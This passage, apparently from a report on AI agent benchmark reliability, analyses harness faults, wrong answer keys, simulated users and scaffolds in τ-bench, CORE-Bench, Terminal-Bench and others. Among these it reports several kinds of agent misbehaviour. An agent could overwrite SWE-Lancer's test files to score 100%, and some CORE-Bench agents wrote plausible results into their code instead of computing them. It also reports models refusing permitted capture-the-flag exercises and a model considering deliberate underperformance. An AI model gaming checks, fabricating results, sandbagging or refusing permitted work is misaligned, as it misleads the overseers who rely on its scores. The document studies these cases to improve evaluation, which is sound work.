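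These errors apply to a score on one fixed set of tasks. A company usually wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same sort, and then the choice of tasks adds another error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty with 20 trials each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 2.0 points for those particular tasks and 7.3 points for the population they came from. Treating the 400 trials as independent tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too small for the population. More trials per task would shrink the 2.0 points towards zero but leave most of the 7.3, and only more tasks would reduce the remainder. Neither more trials nor more tasks would remove a fault in the test, and running a flawed task 1,000 times would only give a very precise estimate of the wrong score.

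Small samples also make it hard to recognise a permanent fault. If a task fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The limit falls to 14% after 20 straight failures and 7% after 40, which is a reason to run 40-odd trials per retail task, as Yao and colleagues did when checking τ-bench. The usual estimate of the standard error doesn't help here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, it is exactly zero when a task has passed every trial or failed every trial.

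A tester can check whether a repair changed the score by comparing results on the same tasks before and after, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two tests of this kind. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that went from inconsistent to always passed with the number that went the other way. If eight of 50 tasks improved and one got worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes per task, so it also counts a task that improved from two passes in five to four.

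### Injecting errors on purpose

Claw-Eval's main comparison covers 14 models with no injected errors. In its error-injection experiment, Ye and colleagues added intermittent faults while three of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5-Turbo, attempted 161 office-type tasks involving simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records. Each call to a service had a fault with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Of the injected faults, 35% were messages that the agent had sent too many requests, 35% were server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds. Each agent attempted each task three times at every error rate.

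Pass@3 stayed nearly flat, while Pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 70.8% to 56.5% on Pass^3 and from about 81% to 77% on Pass@3. Additional models lost an average of 9.3 points on Pass^3 and 3.1 on Pass@3. With 161 tasks, the standard error of each score is at most about four points, so the larger drops in Pass^3 are well beyond what chance would explain.

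The calculation predicts this pattern for intermittent faults. If q were the same for every task, faults in just 7% of trials would be enough to cut Claude Opus 4.6's Pass^3 by a fifth, which is how much it fell.

Whether the drop reflects the agent's robustness or the test's noise depends on whether the agent can recover from an error, and here it can retry the call. At the highest rate, 42% of calls return an error message. Suppose a task needs ten successful calls, and delays do no harm. An agent that never retries would complete the task in 0.4% of trials, one that tries each call up to three times in 46%, and one that tries up to five times in 88%. In three trials, the last agent would almost always complete the task at least once, but it would complete it all three times only 67% of the time. So q is partly a property of the agent in this experiment, and the differences between models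 under the same error rate measure robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, degraded nearly twice as much as GLM-5-Turbo. The absolute size of the drop also depends on the error rate the testers chose, and few real services fail 60% of the time.

The grading also adds to the drop. If the agent breaks no safety rule, its score is 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness, and it passes at 0.75 or higher. Robustness is the share of tools with errors that later gave the agent a successful response, and it is 1 if no errors occur. An agent that completes 80% of a task therefore scores 0.84 without injected errors. If it completes just as much but recovers only one of two failing tools, it scores 0.74 and fails. So in some of the trials that no longer pass, the agent may have completed just as much of the task.

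Pass^3 also depends on the scaffold. Claw-Eval's scaffold has no retry rules tailored to particular models, and companies' products built on these models differ in their retry policies. A scaffold that automatically repeated failed calls could recover much of the lost Pass^3 without any change to the model. Retries can't recover what is lost to a wrong answer key, because an agent that repeats the correct action gets the same failing grade.

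Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.2 and found a more reassuring result: most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness. Their measure divides average accuracy with faults by average accuracy without them. The two findings are compatible because a small average loss can become a large one over repeated trials. An agent that kept 97% of its single-trial success rate would score 0.97 on their measure, but its pass^8 would fall by 22% if the loss were spread evenly over the tasks.

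## 2025: audits find τ-bench scores that are too high

The first outsiders to audit τ-bench mostly found trials that passed although the agent had not done the job. The calculations so far deal with the opposite error, in which a fault in the test turns a success into a failure.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and applied it to ten of them, including τ-bench. They list six newly discovered faults, five of which raised scores. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the files that tested its work and score 100% without solving anything. The sixth fault lowered scores in OSWorld, a test of computer use. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

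### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal doesn't change the database, so the answer key is an unchanged database, with no text that the agent must mention. An agent that never looks anything up also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

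Zhu and colleagues tested this with a do-nothing agent, a program that ends every task immediately. It passed 38% of the 50 airline tasks, more than the 35.2% Yao and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o, and 6% of the 115 retail tasks. A second program, which sends the customer all the data it has, did slightly better. In a few tasks, the text the agent must mention is as short as "4", so a large enough dump of data will contain it.

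| Agent | Airline, k = 1 | Airline, k = 4 | Retail, k = 1 | Retail, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 38% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dumps all its data | 40% | 40% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 46.0% | 22.5% | 69.2% | 46.2% |

Pass^k does not lower the do-nothing agent's score, because it penalises inconsistency and this agent gets the same results in every trial. It passes 19 airline tasks and fails the other 31, so its pass^k and pass@k are both 38% for any k. A model that refused every request would pass the same 19 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than the do-nothing agent on single airline trials but well below it when it must pass a task in all four trials.

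Zhu and colleagues say that the fault overestimates performance by 38%. That is right for the do-nothing agent, which deserves zero, but for a working agent it is an upper limit. A working agent gains only when it handles one of these tasks badly and still happens to leave the database alone, perhaps because it gives up halfway. Suppose an agent correctly refuses in 60% of trials, and half of its other trials also end with an unchanged database. It then passes 80% of the time. If its trials are independent, the 19 tasks add this much to its overall airline score:

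| k | Points it earned | Points it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

The unearned share of the points rises from a quarter at k = 1 to nine-tenths at k = 8. Repeated trials magnify an intermittent fault that favours the agent just as they magnify one that hurts it, at least relative to the score.

*TAU-bench Airline*, the public results page of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, lists 26 results between 10% and 56%, and 13 of them are below the 38% that a do-nothing agent scores. The lowest result, from DeepSeek R1, corresponds to five tasks out of 50, so that agent must have failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. It may have made changes that it should have refused to make, or the harness may have failed it for some other reason, but the score doesn't show which.

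Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's official scorer more directly in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They reran the scorer on a recorded trial that had passed, and it returned 1. It returned 0 when they corrupted one of the trial's database changes or replaced a required answer with a wrong one. So the scorer can detect errors when a task requires a change or an answer. But when they gave it an empty trial, the trial passed on five of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

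That is about two tasks fewer than Zhu and colleagues found. Both teams describe the same fault, a task that requires no change and no particular text, but Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the earlier figure. Edits to the task files between the two counts could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

The checklist also helps to explain why this first audit found so few flaws that lowered agents' scores. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for correct answer keys and for solvable tasks, citing the τ-bench paper's own account of its checks. Reviewers who later compared the keys with the policies found many wrong keys. The audit also credited τ-bench with reference solutions that could serve as an automatic solver. Such a solver can show that the harness works, but it can't reveal a wrong key, because replaying the key's actions always produces the key's end state.

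### Test examples in the prompt

τ-bench comes with several scaffolds. One of them, the "few-shot" scaffold, puts worked examples into the agent's prompt so that the model can imitate them. The team behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used it for airline tests in 2025 and spent about $1,000 on the runs.

The team then searched its transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read each transcript and flag those that match a written description. The search led to the file from which the scaffold loaded its airline examples. Some of the examples came from the test itself, so models had been given test material before the test. The team called the resulting scores meaningless and excluded them, which reduced its set of transcripts from 2,184 to 1,634. It removed the results from the public page on 8 December 2025.

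The faulty file was part of the official τ-bench code, and the team believes it would have missed the problem by looking only at final scores. More trials would not have exposed the problem either, because the prompt contains the same examples every time and an agent that copies from them will succeed consistently.

Automated reading has its own errors. People checked 36 τ-bench transcripts that Docent had flagged for a different problem, wrong details in the final tool call, and agreed with 94% of the flags. This check measures false alarms but not missed faults, since finding those would have required reading long transcripts that Docent had not flagged.

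The leak may not affect the retail tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 of those tasks, once each, and the few-shot scaffold gave no visible advantage over the ordinary tool-calling one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 tasks with either scaffold. With the few-shot scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed eight tasks instead of ten, and GPT-4o passed nine instead of ten. These differences are within the noise, since repeating one 15-task run changed its result by two tasks. The runs did not measure how much the leak raised airline scores.

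### Mistakes by the simulated user

The leaderboard team also told Docent to look for τ-bench failures caused by the simulated user. In the team's example, the simulated user asks for a refund even though its instructions are to keep the reservation.

Sierra had already measured how often such mistakes happen. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench that keeps the retail and airline businesses and adds a telephone company. They ran conversations with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user. Two people reviewed each conversation, checking every turn by the simulated user against its general guidelines, task instructions and available tools, and judging whether it was natural and consistent. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

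| Business | Conversations | With a critical error | With only benign errors | Total with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The airline figure seems to conflict with the earlier review by Yao and colleagues, which attributed only 2% to 4% of failed airline trials to the simulated user. GPT-4.1 passed 56% of airline tasks in Sierra's tests, so about 44 of 100 conversations would have failed. If 13 of those contained a critical error, the simulated user contributed to roughly 30% of the failures. The two reviews used different models and revised tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the difference in method probably explains more. The earlier reviewers had to choose one cause for each failure, while the later ones checked the simulated user's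 messages for mistakes.

Critical errors on airline tasks cut pass^5 by half if they have a 13% chance of occurring in every trial, but by only about 13% if they are permanent faults in 13% of the tasks. The published counts don't show which is closer to the truth, though a confusing instruction would tend to cause the same mistake repeatedly.

Benign errors may instead raise the score. Under the guidelines, the simulated user should reveal information gradually, when the agent asks for it. A simulated user that reveals everything in its first message breaks this rule and makes the task easier. The reviewers classified errors by whether they blocked the task, and had no category for errors that helped the agent.

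### What τ²-bench changed

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user has its own tools for operating a mock phone. In one task, the phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user calls a tool to read the phone's status and reports the result. When the agent suggests reseating the card, the simulated user calls another tool, and the phone's signal returns. The simulated user has less to invent or remember because it can check the phone. The simulated user may use a tool only when the agent asks, so that it does not solve the problem by itself.

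The tasks are also checked to make sure an agent can't pass without fixing the problem. A program builds each task from small faults. Every fault has a function that creates it, actions that fix it, and a test of the final state. The program then confirms that the task is solved after all the fixes and not before, so an agent that did nothing would leave the phone without service and fail.

Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate in telecom. Reviewers found errors in 20 of 50 retail conversations and eight of 50 telecom conversations, a larger drop than chance would readily explain. The drop in critical errors, from six to three, could easily be luck. The paper is also inconsistent about the critical errors, since according to a table caption the reviewers found none in telecom. Retail and telecom differ in their tasks as well as their designs, and the researchers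 had not yet tried giving tools to the simulated users in retail and airline.

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a simulated user, giving the agent a written description of the problem and control of the phone. Single-trial success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of guiding another person. Critical errors by the simulated user can explain only a little of it. GPT-4.1 scored 34% with the simulated user, and if 6% of conversations were lost to such errors, excluding those conversations would raise its score to about 36%.

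### Simulated customers and real people

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated user with people, who followed τ-bench's written instructions for playing the customer. The agent and the grading stayed the same.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the retail score was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They then had people play the customer in 18 retail tasks. They chose three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five, in five trials with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o passed 45.2%.

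The overall difference was small, but there were larger differences in both directions among tasks with different simulated pass rates. On the tasks that GPT-4o had passed in three of five simulated trials, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. On the tasks it had never passed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, so failing all five trials did not mean that the agent lacked the skill. Some of this second gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since an agent that passes a task 31% of the time still has a 16% chance of failing it five times in a row. Each level of simulated success also contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result substantially.

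The pass rate also depended on who played the customer. GPT-4o passed 50.6% of trials with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 or over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. A simulated user that writes in one style would not reveal this difference.

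In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, with 451 people and 31 models as customers. They found that simulated users create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than with people. The models were more cooperative than people and gave complete information early. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where a person might have objected.

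More capable models sometimes played the customer less realistically. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rate with a model as the customer and its success rate with people. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 points for the newer GPT-5.1. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so on this measure GPT-4o was almost as good a stand-in as another group of people.

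These findings are compatible with Sierra's count of critical errors. A simulated user can raise the average score by making most conversations easier than a real customer would, and still ruin one conversation in eight, which can greatly reduce pass^k.

Success rates with people are also an imperfect standard. The participants followed a script, and the grader compared the result with an answer key that assumed they followed it exactly. A participant who forgot a condition, or accepted a flight that the script ruled out, could make a competent agent fail, just as a careless simulated user could. Zhou and colleagues also kept the original tasks, including those with known faults, which makes the comparison between human and simulated users fair but still affects the success rates with both.

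## 2025 and 2026: harness faults found by reading transcripts

The first outside audits of τ-bench mostly found faults that raised scores. In other benchmarks, researchers who read failed transcripts in 2025 and 2026 found many faults that lowered scores. Some harnesses lacked software that the agent needed, some graders rejected correct answers, and some scaffolds hindered the model or stopped it too early.

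Kirgis and colleagues collected several of these cases and gave most of them a single percentage, without saying what it was a percentage of. A "16% underestimation" of a score of 60% could mean that the right score was 76%, 16 percentage points higher, or that the recorded score was 16% below a right score of about 71%. For two of the cases, Transluce, which built the transcript-reading tool Docent, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* report scores from before and after the repair. These scores show that both cited figures are in percentage points.

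| Benchmark and model | Fault | Figure as cited | Score before and after | Points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode (hacking), GPT-4o | Missing software packages | 10% | 68.6% to 78% | 9.4 | 14% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research), Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly over-strict grading | 17% | 77.8% to 95.5% | 17.7 | 23% |
| HCAST (mostly software tasks), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bug in the scoring | 16% | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |
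| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs), leading models | Weaker scaffold | Up to 20% | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |

The before-and-after scores are ordinary success rates, so they do not show how much each fault would have lowered pass^k.

### Refusals

The 71 hacking exercises in AISI's transcript study are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent had a command line, Python, two tools for taking programs apart, and a tool for submitting the flag, with no limit on wrong guesses. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

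AISI's testers first read a sample of failed transcripts, then used a program to search the transcripts for the problems they had noticed. They found the worst problem by looking at transcript length. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and the shorter ones were usually successes. But about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, had roughly 800 messages, and in 95% of its messages in those transcripts B4 apologised instead of attempting the exercise. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt. The tool could only check flags, so the harness treated the apologies as wrong guesses.

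Model B5 refused in similar words in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of all its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. B5 was its developer's newest model, so refusals may have lowered even one of the two top scores.

Other models gave up gradually. On ten exercises that no model solved, three models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. Two of these models and one other also wrote longer messages and called tools less often as the attempt went on. Whenever a message contained no tool call, the scaffold automatically prompted the model to continue. AISI suspects that these prompts made the problem worse by filling the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

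The testers also looked for ordinary bugs and found few. Hardly any tool calls failed because the harness could not read them, and no transcript was short enough to suggest a broken grader. AISI had set reasoning effort to high, but two of the reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, so that setting may not have worked as intended.

AISI did not rerun the exercises with different prompts, so there is no corrected score for B4. How much the refusals lowered its scores depends on how they were distributed. Suppose B4 could solve every exercise it attempted. If it refused at random in 30% of trials, its pass@10 would still be almost 100%, but its pass^5 would be only 17%. If it always refused the same 30% of the exercises, both would be 70%. AISI says B4 did not attempt about a third of the tasks, which suggests the refusals were concentrated in particular exercises.

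An AI agent can consider underperforming on purpose without any effect on its score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trial in which o3 did this and then answered honestly.

### Missing software and misleading errors

InterCode also contains capture-the-flag exercises. Docent flagged transcripts in which GPT-4o tried to use software packages that the test environment lacked. When Transluce added the packages, the same model's solve rate rose by 9.4 points, which eliminated three in ten of its failures. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a version of the benchmark for AISI's testing software, includes extra packages that agents commonly use to solve the exercises.

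Whether a missing package is a fault in the test depends on what the agent could have done about it. If the agent had internet access and permission to install software, a competent one would have installed the package itself. Otherwise, it could only look for another method, and if there was none, it would fail in every trial.

Barriers of this kind are common. The leaderboard team searched transcripts from CORE-Bench, AssistantBench (web research) and SciCode (scientific programming) for crashed browsers, unavailable files, missing packages and similar problems. Agents met at least one of these problems in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Fixing the environment wouldn't necessarily turn all of those failures into passes, because even successful runs on SciCode and CORE-Bench almost always included a failed tool call. Transluce's result is better evidence because Transluce removed the barrier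 and measured again.

Transcripts sometimes explain inconsistency that looks random. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads pages of trade records, removes duplicates and submits the result. GPT-4o solved one task perfectly in 14 of 30 trials and scored zero in the other 16. That is a 47% success rate and a pass^2 of 21%, with no obvious pattern in the scores alone.

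The transcripts show that GPT-4o began all 30 trials by requesting page 0, although the numbering starts at 1. The server rejected the request with an error message that carried the same "retry" flag it uses for temporary faults. In the 14 successful trials, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the 16 failures, it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted an empty file and truthfully reported that it could not fetch the data. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates correctly.

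GPT-4o is partly at fault, since an agent that has failed several times in the same way should try something else. But the server's message also included an instruction to retry a request that could never succeed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to GPT-4o's unreliable recovery from errors. They do not report a run with a corrected message, which would show how many of the 16 failures the flag caused.

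### Correct answers marked wrong

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. The public results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives percentages that correspond to 45 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 35 of them running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. Nicholas Carlini, who submitted that result, told the leaderboard team about problems with the grading. The team checked these problems over three days in December 2025 and published its findings in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

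One problem was that the grader allowed the least numerical error on the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard formula gives the mean plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs produced 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the grader would accept anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. If all three produced exactly 0.8213, the standard deviation and the tolerance would both be zero. An answer that differed only in the tenth decimal place, because another computer rounded differently, would then fail.

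Some questions were also ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. One task was impossible because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The team removed that task and regraded the others by hand, which raised the score to 42 of 44 tasks, or 95.5%. Removing the impossible task accounted for about two of the 17.7 points gained, and regrading accounted for the rest. Kirgis and colleagues overstate the effect of the strict intervals by attributing the whole gain to them.

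The corrected score of 95.5% is not comparable with the other agents' automatic scores, because the results page lists a hand-checked score only for this agent. The team's post also does not mention checking the 35 passes in the same way, and reviewing only failures can only raise a score. The team's earlier search of transcripts had found agents on CORE-Bench that wrote plausible-looking results into their code instead of computing them.

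The team says these faults went unnoticed because, when it built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and failed most of the affected tasks for other reasons. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the graders did not account for. A grading fault can therefore lower the scores of strong agents more than those of weak ones, making progress look slower than it is.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses HCAST to estimate the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in HCAST's scoring led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they don't specify whether the figure refers to a success rate or to that estimated task length. In January 2026, METR revised its wider set of tasks, increasing it from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It removed 15 tasks and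 changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could easily cheat. Fixing the descriptions and scoring errors would tend to raise scores, while preventing cheating would lower them.

A grader can also mark an agent down for obeying one of two conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions require a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. The scaffold that the leaderboard team used required an answer anyway, with a separate field set to "false". Some models wrote their reason for not answering in the answer field, and the grader treated it as a wrong answer. AssistantBench's instructions also prohibit guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct information because it wasn't sure it had found enough. Some users would prefer an agent this cautious, even though its caution looks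 like a failure to answer.

### One model in several scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5 had gained even more on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold, before anyone corrected the grading. The leaderboard team normally tests every model under the same conditions in CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark. Switching to Claude Code changed the scores as follows.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
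|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent but 36 points lower in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run, so chance could explain why Opus 4.1 passed four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. It could hardly explain why Opus 4.5 passed 16 more. The team is unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

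The 42% score is a poor measure of what Opus 4.5 can do, and this is under-elicitation in the narrow sense. Using one scaffold for every model handicapped some models more than others, although it looked fair.

Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that better scaffolds raised leading models' performance by as much as 20% on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software projects. They add that developers increasingly tune their models for their own scaffolds, so a failure in an open-source scaffold may not recur in the developer's product.

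Published results often do not give enough detail to separate these effects. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two SWE-bench results for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The two reports had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed, and the researchers could not determine which figure to cite. They also found that none of the eight agent benchmark papers they checked fully identified the software environment in which the agents ran. One person did all the scoring, so another reader might disagree on borderline cases.

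τ-bench has a similar problem within its own code, which includes four scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues point out two differences between them that a user would not notice from the scores. A model sometimes requests several tool calls in one message. The ordinary tool-calling scaffold runs the first call and drops the rest. If the dropped call was a lookup, the agent loses little more than a turn. If a customer wanted to cancel two bookings, the second booking would stay in the database, and the trial would fail unless the agent noticed and tried again.

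The other difference is how the scaffolds handle errors in JSON, the text format in which a model writes the details of a tool call. The tool-calling scaffold ends the trial if the JSON is malformed, for example because a quotation mark is missing. The ReAct scaffold, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action, lets the trial continue after the same error.

Even a rare formatting error could greatly reduce pass^k. If one call in 100 contained malformed JSON and a task needed ten calls, the error would end about 10% of trials. This would reduce the task's single-trial success rate by about 10% and its pass^8 by about 55%. The model is partly responsible because it makes the mistake, but a company could easily write a scaffold that prompts it to retry the call.

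Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often either problem occurs. In their small comparison, GPT-4o passed ten of 15 retail tasks with the tool-calling scaffold and six with ReAct, the more forgiving scaffold. Two Claude models also had their lowest scores with ReAct. The scaffolds differ in other ways, and a gap of four tasks isn't conclusive in runs this noisy. The two rules can make a capable agent fail, but nobody has shown that they explain much of τ-bench's low scores.

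A scaffold can also hide a model's weaknesses. ComtradeBench's original scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the data by itself. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, almost as much as the 97.5 scored by two leading models. Zhang and colleagues then had seven models do these steps themselves and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On the task with duplicate records, four models scored 1 out of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and two models scored 0.

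### Budgets that end the attempt

Most harnesses stop an agent after a set time, number of steps or number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The end of the transcript shows whether the agent gave up or the harness cut it off, which the final score usually doesn't show.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of multi-step cyber attacks in which performance was still rising at 50 million tokens. The rise was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of points, though they do not say how many. In its capture-the-flag study, AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth as many. The exercises were different, so the same curve may not apply, but some of those agents might have succeeded with more tokens.

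A tight limit is realistic for a shop, which will not spend millions of tokens on one refund, but a well-funded attacker might pay for a long attempt.

Some token budgets are too small for an agent to complete the task. One ComtradeBench task requires the agent to submit 750 records in a single tool call. Each record takes about 54 tokens, so a complete answer needs about 40,500. The harness allowed 6,000 tokens for some models and 12,000 for others, enough for about 15% or 30% of the records. All six models tested scored below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all the records they submitted were correct, but most of the required records were missing. Zhang and colleagues calculated the limit these budgets imposed and left the task out of their main results.

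### The repairs to Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Its maintainers have corrected the whole benchmark more than once. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Users had reported many of the faults, and 11 of the fixes drew on a corrected version by the AI company Z.AI.

In nine tasks, something the agent needed from the internet had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Other tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different system.

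A mismatch between instructions and tests usually affects every trial, while a task with barely enough resources may fail in only some trials. Terminal-Bench published average accuracy, so the effect of these faults on pass^k is unknown.

Most of the agents the maintainers compared did better on version 2.1. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The announcement does not specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points, but it refers to a chart of average accuracy, so the figure is probably in percentage points and equal to about 11 tasks. Every task was now solved at least once, including several that no agent had solved in version 2.0. Anthropic's rule of thumb therefore held, at least for this benchmark, because the tasks that no agent could pass were not simply too hard.

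Terminal-Bench's maintainers continued the repairs in version 4.0, released in August 2026, fixing 19 tasks and removing eight. They removed two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were too easy, meaning that every current model the maintainers considered solved them five times out of five.

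They also ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than necessary, to find limits that would not affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with the output limit, using 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet 5's score may still be too low.

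Removing tasks changes scores too. Removing the two refused tasks raises the average of any model that had refused them, although the refusals would still be a problem for a company that needed such work done. Removing the two easy tasks slightly lowers every current model's average. The difference between a model's scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 therefore does not show how much it has improved.

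Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results remain valid. If the first number changes, testers must run the agents again because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If the second changes, they need only regrade the old trials, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Correcting a wrong answer key would normally require only regrading, if the tester had kept the final state of each trial.

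## December 2025 to March 2026: repairing the τ-bench tasks

In December 2025, a team at Amazon published τ-bench Verified, a corrected version of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). The team had been studying records of trials to learn which mistakes make an agent fail. They decided they could not trust the results without checking the tasks, so they reviewed every task by hand. They estimated that faults in the tasks limited any agent to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. The same problems persisted in τ²-bench.

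### Answer keys that broke the rules

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows a travel certificate as compensation only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither. The agent should look up the booking, confirm the facts and make no changes to the database. But the answer key listed a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed every trial, while one that broke it by issuing the certificate could pass.

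Some retail keys contained an exchange of an item for itself, although the policy requires a different option. This happened in a task where a customer wants to swap an item for the cheapest version, and in exchanges of an e-reader and a pair of boots.

Other corrections concern tasks with several valid solutions. One airline customer wants to upgrade a booking from basic economy to economy, replace the passenger and add three bags. The original key listed these changes in one order, and the corrected key accepts three. Cuadron and colleagues say the original unfairly penalised agents that chose another valid order. This is doubtful, because the grader compares only the final database with the key, not the steps in between. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many AI models, describes a trial of what appears to be the same task on its results page, *τ²-Bench: Airline*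 (2026). GPT-5.1 replaced the passenger before upgrading the cabin and passed, although the key lists the upgrade first.

A second valid solution causes failures if it leaves the database in a different state from the first. In another airline task, the answer key accepted a new booking only if it had no checked bags, but the customer could take three bags for free. An agent that added the free bags in half of its trials would pass five trials in a row only 3% of the time.

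Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks, but they don't explain how they calculated the ceilings. The retail ceiling can be reconstructed from the corrections. Eight of the 18 appear to change only the order of the actions or the lookups along the way, which the grader ignores. The other ten change the final database. An agent that could not pass those ten tasks could pass at most 105 of the 115 retail tasks, or 91%.

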